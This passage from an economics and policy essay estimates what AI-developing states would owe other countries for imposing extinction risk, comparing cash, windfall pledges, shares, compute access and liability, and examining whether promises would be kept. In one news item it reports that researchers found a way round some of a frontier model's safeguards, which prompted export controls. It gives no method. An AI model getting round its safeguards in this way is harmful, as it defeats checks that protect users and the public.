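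The pay people accept for dangerous work can be used to estimate how much compensation a given risk would require. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses 953 estimates from 68 labour-market studies to examine how the value of a statistical life changes with income. It finds that, outside the United States, this value rises roughly in proportion to income, so a country with half the income of another has about half the value. Starting from an American value of $9.6 million, it calculates averages of $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million for high-income countries.

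If the value of life is proportional to income, a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption in every country, and the ceiling returns to 18 per cent for all of them. A poor country would then ask for fewer dollars than a rich one, but the same percentage of its income.

The evidence for the poorest countries is thin, though. Viscusi and Masterman's studies covered 13 countries besides the United States. Most were rich and none was among the world's poorest, so the $107,000 figure is an extrapolation. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, likewise say that researchers know less about how much people in poorer countries value reducing their risk of death.

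Studies that include surveys mostly find that the value of life is proportional to income, with some signs that it falls faster than income. Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found that among lower-income countries a 1 per cent difference in income is associated with a difference of about 1 per cent in the value of life. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, which pools 276 studies from 49 countries, puts the figure at 1.0 to 1.1 in most of its main estimates but at 1.16 to 2.14 among low- and middle-income countries. At 1.5, the country with a quarter of American consumption would have a ceiling of 31 per cent. A ceiling of 73 per cent would require a figure of about 2.8, well above the OECD's range. Poorer countries may be willing to accept somewhat more risk for money than rich ones, but far less than the unadjusted formula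 implies.

### The price for all non-developer states

These values can be used to estimate roughly how much it would cost to compensate every non-developer state for a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The world produces about $110 trillion a year, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The United States and China account for roughly $50 trillion, which leaves $60 trillion for everyone else. The American value of $10 million is about 118 times American output per person. If that ratio holds everywhere, compensation for a 1 per cent risk would equal 1.18 years of the other countries' output, or about $70 trillion.

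About $27 trillion of this would go to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Their average income is $4,200, and each would get about $5,000. The other $44 trillion would go to roughly 1.1 billion people in rich countries, at about $40,000 each. Paying everyone $100,000, the price for an American, would cost $650 trillion. Whether a government may accept less compensation because its citizens are poorer is a moral question.

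The total could easily be too low. In Viscusi and Masterman's figures, a life is worth about 170 times yearly income, which would raise the total to about $100 trillion. Based on their averages, compensation for a 1 per cent risk would be around $21 billion for Malawi and around $8 trillion for Japan.

Spread evenly over 40 years, $70 trillion is $1.8 trillion a year, or about 6 per cent of American output. That is a huge transfer, but two very rich countries could make it if AI made them much richer still.

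The benefits that non-developer states get from foreign AI count towards this compensation. If every one of these states gained the 4 per cent that the International Monetary Fund thought possible for Sub-Saharan Africa, and the gain built up evenly over ten years and then lasted, it would average 3.5 per cent over 40 years. A 1 per cent risk requires 4.8 per cent, so the gain would cover almost three-quarters of the compensation, leaving about $19 trillion.

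That is probably too generous to the developer. A slower, safer project would bring many of the same gains a few years later, so a developer that could have built it should get credit only for the gains the risky project adds.

The gains could also be far larger than 4 per cent. In Coefficient Giving's main scenario, AI and robots take over all economic tasks in the leading economies within 15 years, and growth there climbs towards 18 per cent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, although they still end up much richer than they are now.

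The later these gains arrive, the less risk they offset. If consumption doubled immediately, it would offset a 10 per cent risk, but if it doubled after 20 of a person's remaining 40 years, it would offset about 5 per cent. The gains from very powerful AI also should not be weighed against the risk from a modest kind because, as Jones points out, the AI most likely to raise living standards enormously is also the most likely to threaten human survival.

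Existing offers are tiny by comparison. The UN has proposed a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. It isn't meant as compensation for risk, but if it were, it would come to 56 cents for each of those 5.4 billion people. At the values used here, that would compensate for an extinction risk of about one in 900,000.

### Why the prices add up

A company with toxic waste to bury can look for the town that minds least and pay only that town. A state developing AI can't confine the risk of extinction to the countries that would accept the least compensation. If its project carries a 1 per cent risk, Malawi and Japan both bear it, and Malawi's consent does nothing to protect the Japanese.

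The project is therefore efficient only if the developer's gain exceeds the sum of everyone else's minimum compensation:

G > H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ

As before, G is the developer's gain, net of the danger to its own people. Each H is the minimum compensation one outside country would require, net of its gains from the developer's AI. A developer could pass this test if only Malawi is counted and still fail it badly once Japan, India and Europe are included.

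At a 1 per cent risk, full compensation is quite possible. These estimates assume that the United States and China are a single developer, that there are no spillovers to other countries, and that everyone consumes about two-thirds of output, as Americans do. The developer's consumption would have to rise by about 5 per cent to make up for the risk to its own people, and by nearly 6 per cent more to pay everybody else. Growth of 10 per cent a year would deliver the required 11 per cent rise within about a year, though the rise would have to last. At a 10 per cent risk, the developer's consumption would have to more than triple, and above a certain level of risk no economic gain would be enough.

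A fast project that passes this test may still be worse than a slower one, as in the earlier example of the two states. At the values above, each extra tenth of a percentage point of risk costs the world about $13 trillion, including about $7 trillion for non-developer states. A delay that cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than $13 trillion in lost benefits.

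AI companies have little reason to make this comparison, since they don't bear most of these costs. Jones ends his paper on spending by warning that the companies' actions have huge effects on others, and that without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient.

Adding up the prices also gives the most worried country a lot of influence over the total. If the risk is above one country's ceiling, that country's minimum compensation is infinite, and so is the sum. No deal could then satisfy everyone, even if all the other countries would accept a modest payment.

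### How disagreement about the odds changes the price

All these prices depend on a probability that nobody knows. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 per cent or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Consumption would have to rise by 31 per cent to compensate for a 5 per cent risk and by 100 per cent to compensate for a 10 per cent risk. Non-developer states would together need about $12 trillion a year at the lower risk and about $40 trillion a year at the higher one, which is more than the output of the United States.

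Even sceptics' estimates can imply a large payment. Growiec and Prettner place Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, at the bottom of the range of expert opinion. They represent his view as a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance of extinction after 50 years. If both risks were immediate, the compensation required would be about 10 per cent of consumption.

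A government that can't decide between estimates of the risk should average the probabilities first and then work out the compensation. If it thinks 1 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely to be right, it faces a risk of 5.5 per cent and needs a 35 per cent rise in consumption. A government can therefore reach the ceiling without being convinced that disaster is likely. Suppose it gives a one-in-four chance to the view that extinction is 80 per cent likely and otherwise expects no danger. Its overall estimate is 20 per cent, and with the utility in the table's main column, no payment would be enough.

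Disagreement between governments works differently, because each one decides how much compensation it needs. If half of them put the risk at 1 per cent and the other half at 10 per cent, the first group needs a 5 per cent rise in consumption and the second needs 100 per cent. If the groups are equal in size and wealth, the average rise is 52 per cent, nearly all of it for the second group. That is about half as much again as they would need if they all put the risk at 5.5 per cent.

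A developer state may think all these estimates are far too high. If it believes the risk is 0.01 per cent, it will calculate that $700 billion would compensate every non-developer state, and it may consider an offer of $1 trillion generous. Governments that believe the risk is 5 per cent would want about twelve times that much every year. They could more than triple the price by claiming to believe the risk is 10 per cent.

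## What could be paid, and when it would arrive

Compensating every non-developer state for a 1 per cent risk of extinction would cost about $70 trillion, or $1.8 trillion a year for 40 years. A developer state could pay in cash, promised profits, company shares, computing power or access to its AI. Some of these would reach people now and others only if the project succeeded, and the payer could take some back.

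### Cash and global funds

The simplest arrangement is for a developer state to tax its AI companies and send the money abroad as aid. Dennis and colleagues point out that cash has an advantage over chips or software of the same value because the recipient can spend it on whatever it needs most. The money could go to governments or directly to individuals. Payments need only a vote in the payer's legislature to begin. The legislature can also stop them in any later budget, although it can't easily recover money already sent.

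Voters may well object to paying this much. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that in 2023. If the United States and China split the $1.8 trillion in proportion to their output, each would have to give about 3.6 per cent of its national income, five times the UN's target.

A global fund could collect the money from several states and companies. A UN advisory body recommended one for AI in September 2024, according to a later United Nations report. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. It is unclear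 whether anyone has paid into the fund since.

Guterres has also suggested voluntary ways to raise the money, summarised in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. With "AI development bonds", the fund would borrow against donors' future pledges and spend the money at once. If a donor later broke its pledge, the recipients would already have the money, and the bondholders or a guarantor would bear the loss. With conditional debt forgiveness, a creditor would cancel a poor country's debt in return for spending on AI capacity. Once the creditor had formally cancelled the debt, it couldn't easily revive it.

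Guterres also suggests grants that depend on the recipient's performance. These would be a poor form of compensation, because a country bears the risk from foreign AI whether or not it meets a donor's goals.

Private donors are giving amounts similar to the UN's target. The Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion over two years to AI for health, education and farming, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian report based on an Associated Press story. The foundation's chief executive acknowledged that this is small compared with what technology companies spend on commercial products.

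### Windfall pledges

A *windfall pledge* is an advance commitment to give away part of any extremely large AI profits. The best-known design is in the GovAI report *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). A company would sign a binding contract with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and use it for the common good. The payments would depend on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of *gross world product*, the total output of the world economy.

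The illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The dollar amounts below assume a gross world product of $110 trillion.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in dollars | Share of this band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
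| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

A company with an annual profit of $1 trillion would owe nothing on the first $110 billion and 1 per cent of the remaining $890 billion. It would pay $8.9 billion, or about $1.09 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. A company with a profit of 5 per cent of gross world product, or $5.5 trillion, would owe $9.9 billion on the second band and $880 billion on the third. The total of about $890 billion a year would be 16 per cent of its profit, or about $109 per person.

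The clause therefore pays very little until a company becomes far more profitable than any in history. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned 1 per cent of gross world product. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1 per cent.

If the whole $890 billion went to non-developer states, each of their 6.5 billion people would get $137 a year. At the values used earlier, compensating for a 1 per cent risk of extinction would take about $125 a year for 40 years for the average person in a poorer country, and about $1,000 a year for the average person in a rich one. Equal payments that started at once and lasted 40 years would be enough for the average person in a poorer country, but would cover only about a seventh of what the average person in a rich country needs. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether to divide the money equally among people,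 equally among countries, or in favour of the poor.

The windfall clause was designed mainly to help people who lose work to AI and to reduce inequality. But *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and shorter paper, comes close to the idea of compensation. It objects to a few companies taking the profits partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk".

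The shorter paper also says a pledge might work better than a tax, because a company can make one without the political majority a tax needs and can send the money across borders, whereas a tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. However, a company's pledge doesn't bind its government, which could still tax the profits heavily. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause might excuse a company whose taxes and donations together passed some limit. In that case, money meant for foreigners would go to the developer state's treasury.

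A pledge is cheap for a company that probably won't earn a windfall. The 2019 paper gives the example of a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year and weighted by the 1 per cent chance of owing them, those payments had an expected cost of about $650 million in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues think this low cost makes the pledge legal under American corporate law, which requires directors to act in the company's interest.

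By the same arithmetic, the pledge was worth about 8 cents to each person on Earth. A promise that costs the giver almost nothing can be valuable to the recipients only if they are more patient than the giver or more confident of a windfall. As a company gets closer to windfall profits, the pledge becomes worth more to everyone else and the company has less reason to sign it.

### Shares in AI companies

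A country that received shares in an AI company could turn a future windfall into money today, because the share price already reflects what investors expect the company to earn. The country could sell the shares before anyone knew how the project would end.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a variant of their clause in which a company issues new shares to a non-profit once its profit or market value passes a threshold. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company. This variant loses the advantage of timing, since the shares arrive only after the company has succeeded. Another variant, which OpenAI once used, caps the profit that investors can take and gives away the rest.

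Dennis and colleagues suggest that a public body, perhaps run jointly by several governments, could buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. Whether this compensates anyone depends on who pays for the shares. If a developer state buys them and gives them to Malawi, Malawi gains their full value. If Japan buys them at the market price with its own money, it receives no compensation. Japan would still get some protection against economic disruption, because the shares should rise if foreign AI ruins its industries.

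A *public wealth fund*, which invests on behalf of a population, normally benefits only that population. Alaska's oil fund pays a yearly dividend to residents of Alaska. An American fund that held AI shares could likewise pay every American but no foreigners, unless its founding law reserved some of the money for them.

Shares are harder to take back than a yearly budget payment. A developer state would have to freeze or seize them, as Western governments froze much of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

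### Computing power and access to AI

A developer state can also offer computing power or access to its AI models. The company that owns them bears the cost unless the government buys the service and gives it away. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could pool computing power, as European countries pool money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise it for developers in poorer countries. The recipient could start using either as soon as the agreement took effect, without waiting for anyone to earn a windfall.

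The payer can cut off some kinds of access much more easily than others. A company can end access to an online model or a distant data centre overnight. A country keeps any chips it has installed in its own territory, although they become outdated within a few years. It also keeps any model whose developer has published the *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. However, publishing the weights lets criminals use the model too.

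Some pledges of access don't oblige anyone to provide it. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a text for the 2026 UN climate conference, calls access to computing capacity essential if all countries are to use AI against climate change, but says its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations". Export finance is more concrete, though the country receiving the technology still pays for it. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology, according to Dennis and colleagues.

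Access to AI should be valued as compensation at what it is worth to the recipient, which may be far less than its price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year everywhere. At that price, subscriptions for all 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would come to $1.3 trillion a year, about twice the compensation they would need for a 1 per cent risk. But $240 was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Hardly anyone there would have spent that much on a chatbot, and many people had no reliable electricity or internet connection. Computing power is likewise of little use to a country with too few engineers to use it.

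Access can also be worth more to the recipient than it costs to provide. A model that finds security flaws in a country's banks and power stations might save its government a lot of money, while serving one more customer costs the developer relatively little. In such cases, both sides gain more from an access deal than from a cash payment that costs the same.

### Benefits that might arrive anyway

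Dennis and colleagues also consider whether deliberate sharing is redundant because markets may spread AI's benefits anyway. By January 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Paid models were still expensive for many people. Moderate use of a leading one cost about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. But prices were falling fast, and most people don't need to build their own AI to benefit from it.

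That evidence predates the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos. Poorer countries may be able to buy last year's AI cheaply on the market while the newest models stay with selected American firms. AI also spreads slowly in countries where people lack computers, electricity or training, which are the countries where benefit sharing would do the most good.

If markets do spread the benefits of AI, a developer state owes less compensation but also has less to offer. It can't compensate Malawi with access that Malawi would have had anyway. An access deal compensates a country only to the extent that the AI arrives sooner, costs less or works better than it would have without the deal.

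### What recipients would get in each outcome

The table below assumes the payer keeps every promise. Success means the AI brings its owner enormous profits without causing a catastrophe. Liability means a legal duty to pay for harm that has already happened.

| Payment | Before the outcome is known | After success | After a catastrophe with survivors | After extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in advance | Pays | Recipients keep it | Survivors keep what is left | Nothing |
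| Computing power and access | Pays while access lasts | Pays if access continues | Pays only if the systems still work | Nothing |
| Shares given in advance | Pays through dividends or sale | Pays most | Probably worth little | Nothing |
| Windfall pledge | Almost nothing | Pays if a signatory earns a windfall | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Liability | Pays only for smaller accidents | Nothing for a risk that caused no harm | Pays if victims can claim and somebody can pay | Nothing |

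A windfall pledge pays only after success, because a major catastrophe would probably wipe out the profits. A liability scheme works only if there are survivors who can bring a claim and a defendant who still has money. Either could be missing after a disaster that bankrupted the company or brought down its government. When the risk is extinction, people can benefit only before the outcome is known or in the futures where they survive.

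### Compensation without insurance

A windfall pledge pays only if the disaster doesn't happen, so unlike insurance, it pays nothing to people who suffer the loss. It can still compensate people in advance for the risk, because they are accepting a gamble, and a larger gain if things go well can make up for the chance of disaster. Someone might refuse to bet her savings on a coin toss if winning only doubled them, but agree if winning multiplied them by ten. She gets nothing back if she loses, but she was still right to think the bet was worth taking.

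A pledge has to be larger if survivors might not get it. AI could cause no catastrophe and also earn no windfall, or the windfall could go to a company that never signed. Let p be the risk of extinction, as before, and let q be the chance that the pledge pays if everyone survives. The pledge is exactly enough when

(1 − p) × [q × utility with the payment + (1 − q) × utility without it] = utility without the risk.

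Under the main utility assumption used earlier, offsetting a 1 per cent risk takes a 5 per cent rise in consumption if survivors are certain to be paid. The required rise is 10 per cent if the chance of payment is 50 per cent, and 83 per cent if the chance is 10 per cent. Below a chance of about 4.5 per cent, no payment is large enough.

If the risk of AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, a developer's pledge with only an even chance of being paid can't compensate people, however large the sum. They could still end up worse off because the money might never come.

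When the danger is some years away, starting payments earlier also reduces the amount needed. A person with 40 years left to live might face a 10 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. If payments begin only after the danger has passed, they must double her consumption for the remaining 30 years to compensate her. If they begin at once and continue for life, raising her consumption by 57 per cent is enough, because she is certain to receive the first ten years of payments.

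### Charging for the risk beforehand

Some people who fear extinction would charge AI companies for the risk in advance, an idea known as "apocalypse insurance". Each company would pay everyone it endangers, in proportion to the danger. Ordinary liability insurance would be useless here because an insurer would sell cover against human extinction for almost nothing, knowing that nobody could ever make a claim.

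This payment is a price for imposing a risk, like the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. It has an advantage over a windfall pledge, because people would get the money whatever happened later. It would also give a company a reason to be careful, since a safer project would cost it less.

The charge would be very large, though. At the values used earlier, each tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk costs the world about $13 trillion, so a one-in-a-million risk would cost $13 billion. For a company making $1 trillion a year, a full year's profit would cover a risk of only about one in 13,000. If the researchers who put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent are even roughly right, the charge would in effect be a ban, because no company could pay it.

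Supporters may welcome that result, but critics reply that the charge could also stop a worthwhile project. A project with a 0.4 per cent chance of killing everyone would owe about $52 trillion in advance, even if it were otherwise almost certain to make the world rich and cure most diseases. No company could raise that much, although people might accept the risk if they expected to share in the gains.

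One way round this would be to let companies borrow against their future success or pay with a share of it. But the charge would then amount to a windfall pledge. The company could promise a larger share of a fortune it might never make, pay nothing today, and run the same risk as before. Requiring part of the charge in cash would avoid this, but it would also block some projects that people would have accepted.

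Setting the charge would also be difficult, because insurers base premiums on records of past losses and there are no past human extinctions to work from. Officials would have to choose a probability that nobody could check, which would give them great power over any company they disliked. A charge based on average values would also override people who wouldn't accept the risk for any sum.

Finally, somebody has to collect the money. A government could charge companies on its own territory and send the proceeds abroad, but nobody could force it to, so the payments to other countries would be as voluntary as aid.

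### Liability for smaller catastrophes

Liability schemes suit disasters that leave survivors. Tran compares schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage, and identifies features that might work for AI. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. *Channelling* directs all claims to one party, such as the operator of a nuclear plant, so victims don't have to work out which supplier caused the accident. A pooled fund can pay victims when a single company can't, and governments often cover losses too large for private insurers.

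These features would solve some practical problems. In one of Tran's examples, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives people false health information. The local company is probably liable, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is too. If a scheme channelled claims to a common fund, a patient could collect compensation without suing the American developer. Private insurers are already testing policies that cover losses caused by chatbots' false statements.

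Tran does not propose a particular design and doubts that governments in an AI arms race would agree on one. Governments can justify covering vaccine injuries because vaccination protects everybody, but the case for making taxpayers cover the risks of a private company's AI product is weaker. Slow and scattered harms, such as the gradual loss of a country's industries, would fit poorly into any such scheme because no single accident causes them.

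The damage from a very large disaster would exceed what most defendants could pay. Suppose AI helped a terrorist cause a pandemic that killed 10 million people in non-developer states. At an average of $1.1 million per life, in line with the earlier estimates, the loss would be about $11 trillion. A company with assets of $1 trillion could pay about 9% of that. Since it can't lose more than it owns, it also has little reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to what insurers could cover.

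Courts could try to deal with this by awarding extra damages after a small accident that nearly became a disaster. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. But this works only if a near miss happens first, and the damages would normally go to the victims of the small accident rather than to everyone the company had endangered.

A state that causes the harm can be harder to hold liable than a company. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. A treaty on space objects made the launching state liable without proof of fault. Canada claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million. In 1986 the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet Union had joined no treaty on nuclear liability, and it paid other countries nothing.

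## Whether developer states would keep their promises

Most forms of payment would reach other countries only if the developer state still chose to provide them after building the AI. By then it could be far richer and stronger than when it made the promise, and the countries it owed might have little left to bargain with. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

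### Why a rising power cannot bind itself

The best-known work on commitment problems is about war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two hostile states should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why rational leaders may fight anyway. They may misjudge each other, because each side hides or exaggerates its strength to get better terms. Even when they judge each other correctly, they may not trust each other to uphold a settlement, because no higher authority can enforce it.

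*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that bargains can break down in this way when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. A declining state knows that its rival will be able to demand more later and that the rival can't bind itself not to, so the declining state may fight while it still has a chance. Powell includes disputes over things that themselves shift power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. The land Germany gained at Munich contained much of Czechoslovakia's border defences, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

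Consenting to frontier AI is the same kind of concession if the AI makes the developer state much more powerful. The outsider gives up its objection before it knows whether the developer will pay. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that commitment problems raise the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. Few non-developer states could attack the United States or China, but any with leverage has a similar reason to use it early.

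Acemoglu developed his point about rulers' promises in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). A ruler and his citizens often can't make the deal that Coase's argument would predict, in which they choose the policies that make the country richest and divide the gains, because either side could go back on the division. A ruler who stays in power can keep all the gains, and if he steps down in return for a pension, the citizens can stop paying it.

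British scientists helped build the American atomic bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war. But in 1946, once the United States had the bomb, Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Cooperation resumed in the 1950s, after Britain had developed technology of its own, according to *AI has granted America vast new powers* in The Straits Times.

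### How much of a promise outsiders can believe

Let D be what the developer still owes when the AI exists, and let L₁ be the loss that the outsider could then impose in response to a default. A developer that cares only about its own gain will pay in full only if

D ≤ L₁.

If a developer state owes an outsider more than L₁, the value of the leverage the outsider will have later, it does better to default, or to offer at most L₁ to avoid a dispute. The outsider can therefore believe a promise only up to L₁.

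In the running example, the fast project harms the outsider by 60, and the outsider's leverage before the AI exists is 15. Suppose that leverage falls to 5 afterwards because the developer no longer needs the outsider's machines or markets as much. A promise to pay 60 is then worth at most 5. The developer could keep the 60, lose 5 and finish 55 ahead.

A weak state should therefore be suspicious of a very generous promise. A state with leverage of 15 could never get a real payment of 60, but a developer state loses little by promising 60 if it expects to hand over no more than 5. The weak state would do better to ask for 15 in cash, or for 10 in cash and a promise of 5.

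Splitting the 60 into twelve yearly instalments of 5 would help only if the outsider could impose a fresh loss of 5 every year. The developer would then lose as much as it saved by missing each payment. If the outsider can retaliate only once, the developer loses 5 by defaulting at the start but saves the full 60, so it has no reason to pay even the first instalment. Slow retaliation weakens the promise too. If the yearly losses start a year after the default, and the developer counts a loss next year as 90 per cent of a loss today, the largest believable instalment drops to 4.5.

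A legal right to refuse changes which project gets built, even though it doesn't remove the limit on what the developer can credibly promise. Suppose the project needs the outsider's consent, and the outsider wants 60 to accept the fast project. At most 5 of that can be a promise, so the outsider needs 55 before the AI exists. The developer gains 100, but only once the AI works. If it can raise only 20 in advance, it can offer a total of 25, and the outsider should refuse, even though the fast project would leave them jointly 40 better off. The slow project harms the outsider by only 10, which the developer can easily cover. The weaker the developer's promises are, the more an outsider with a veto should hold out for the less harmful project, provided it can check that the developer builds that one. Without a veto, the outsider gets paid less and the fast project goes ahead.

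It is uncertain how far the leverage of countries outside the race would fall. Leicht expects countries that build their own inferior AI to have very little to offer the leaders, and thinks that exports such as Japanese machines or Milanese suits might earn an ever smaller share of the world economy. AI that could design better chip-making machines would destroy much of the Netherlands' leverage. But that leverage might well grow first, since a month without new machines would cost a developer more as its AI became more profitable. Energy and minerals could also stay scarce for a long time. A state that sells such goods can trust a developer state's promise for longer than one whose main asset is a vote at the UN.

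The formula also leaves out decency and reputation. Governments sometimes pay when nobody could force them to, and a government that expects to make many more deals has reason to protect its reputation. Fearon acknowledges that reputation can make a state's announcements believable if the state expects enough similar dealings in future. But a state that expects AI to put it permanently ahead of all others has less need for a good reputation.

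### What became of earlier promises

The closest precedent is American compensation to the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958. Under a settlement that took effect in 1986, the United States put $150 million into a fund, part of which went to a tribunal that judged the islanders' claims. The tribunal awarded more than $2 billion for damaged land but paid less than 1 per cent of it before the money ran out. It paid roughly three-quarters of the about $96 million it awarded for personal injuries.

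The United States paid the $150 million it had promised, and it has always treated that settlement as full and final. The islanders could ask Congress for more if circumstances changed. They asked in 2000, but the Bush administration advised against paying, and American courts dismissed their lawsuits. In 2024 Congress approved about $2.3 billion over 20 years for the islands, some of which can be spent on needs resulting from the tests. The original money was safe because the United States paid it early, but the two governments had agreed on the amount before anyone had measured the damage.

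In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones deal with climate change. By the OECD's count they managed $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022, so they met the goal two years late. Most of the public money was loans. The pledge didn't set out what each country owed, so nobody could say which countries had fallen short. Individual countries' pledges were vulnerable to elections. In 2014 President Obama promised $3 billion to the UN's Green Climate Fund. He had paid $1 billion of it when he left office, and President Trump refused to pay the rest. President Biden paid another $1 billion in 2023.

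A promise to share technology did worse. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliged companies mining the deep seabed to sell their technology on fair terms to the Enterprise, an international body that was to mine for the benefit of all countries. The United States and other industrial states refused to join on those terms. In 1994, before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially, a new agreement dropped the duty and left the Enterprise and developing states to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. Developing states accepted this because a seabed treaty without the industrial states would have had little money and few miners. Companies exploring for mineral nodules must still survey enough seabed for two mines, one of which the treaty reserves for the Enterprise or developing states.

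In 1970 the UN set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid by the middle of the decade. In 2023 they averaged 0.37 per cent. The United States never accepted the target. Britain met it every year from 2013 to 2020 and made it law in 2015, but cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would go down to 0.3 per cent to pay for defence. The law didn't prevent these cuts because it only requires ministers to explain to Parliament why they missed the target.

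Donors have been more reliable where recipients could withhold something the donors wanted every year. Since 1991, rich states have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty behind the fund, acknowledges that poorer countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on this money. If the payments had stopped, those countries could have kept using the chemicals, and the damage to the ozone layer would have harmed the donors too.

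### The Fable 5 cut-off

A developer state can break a promise of access to AI faster than a promise of money. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

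The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it also trained a new filter to block the method. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

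Washington settled the terms for lifting controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models with the company. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious use. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

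The United States broke no promise to foreign governments here, because it hadn't guaranteed them access. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. In his view, the order was a hasty response to a security scare, using the only legal tool available. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting down its own companies' services.

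Later events are more worrying for a country that might accept access as compensation. In late June, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. The official who went to Washington to sign asked first for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he came home without even an informal one. American policy toward Britain also changed. The US government had asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

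A contract for access could require, say, 90 days' notice before any suspension. But a developer state would almost certainly insist on an exception for security emergencies, and the June order would have qualified for it. The value of the contract would then depend on how often the state declared an emergency.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's promise to limit its investors' profits ended before there was a windfall. In 2019 OpenAI, which had begun as a non-profit, set up a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Everything above the caps would go to the non-profit, whose stated mission is that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity.

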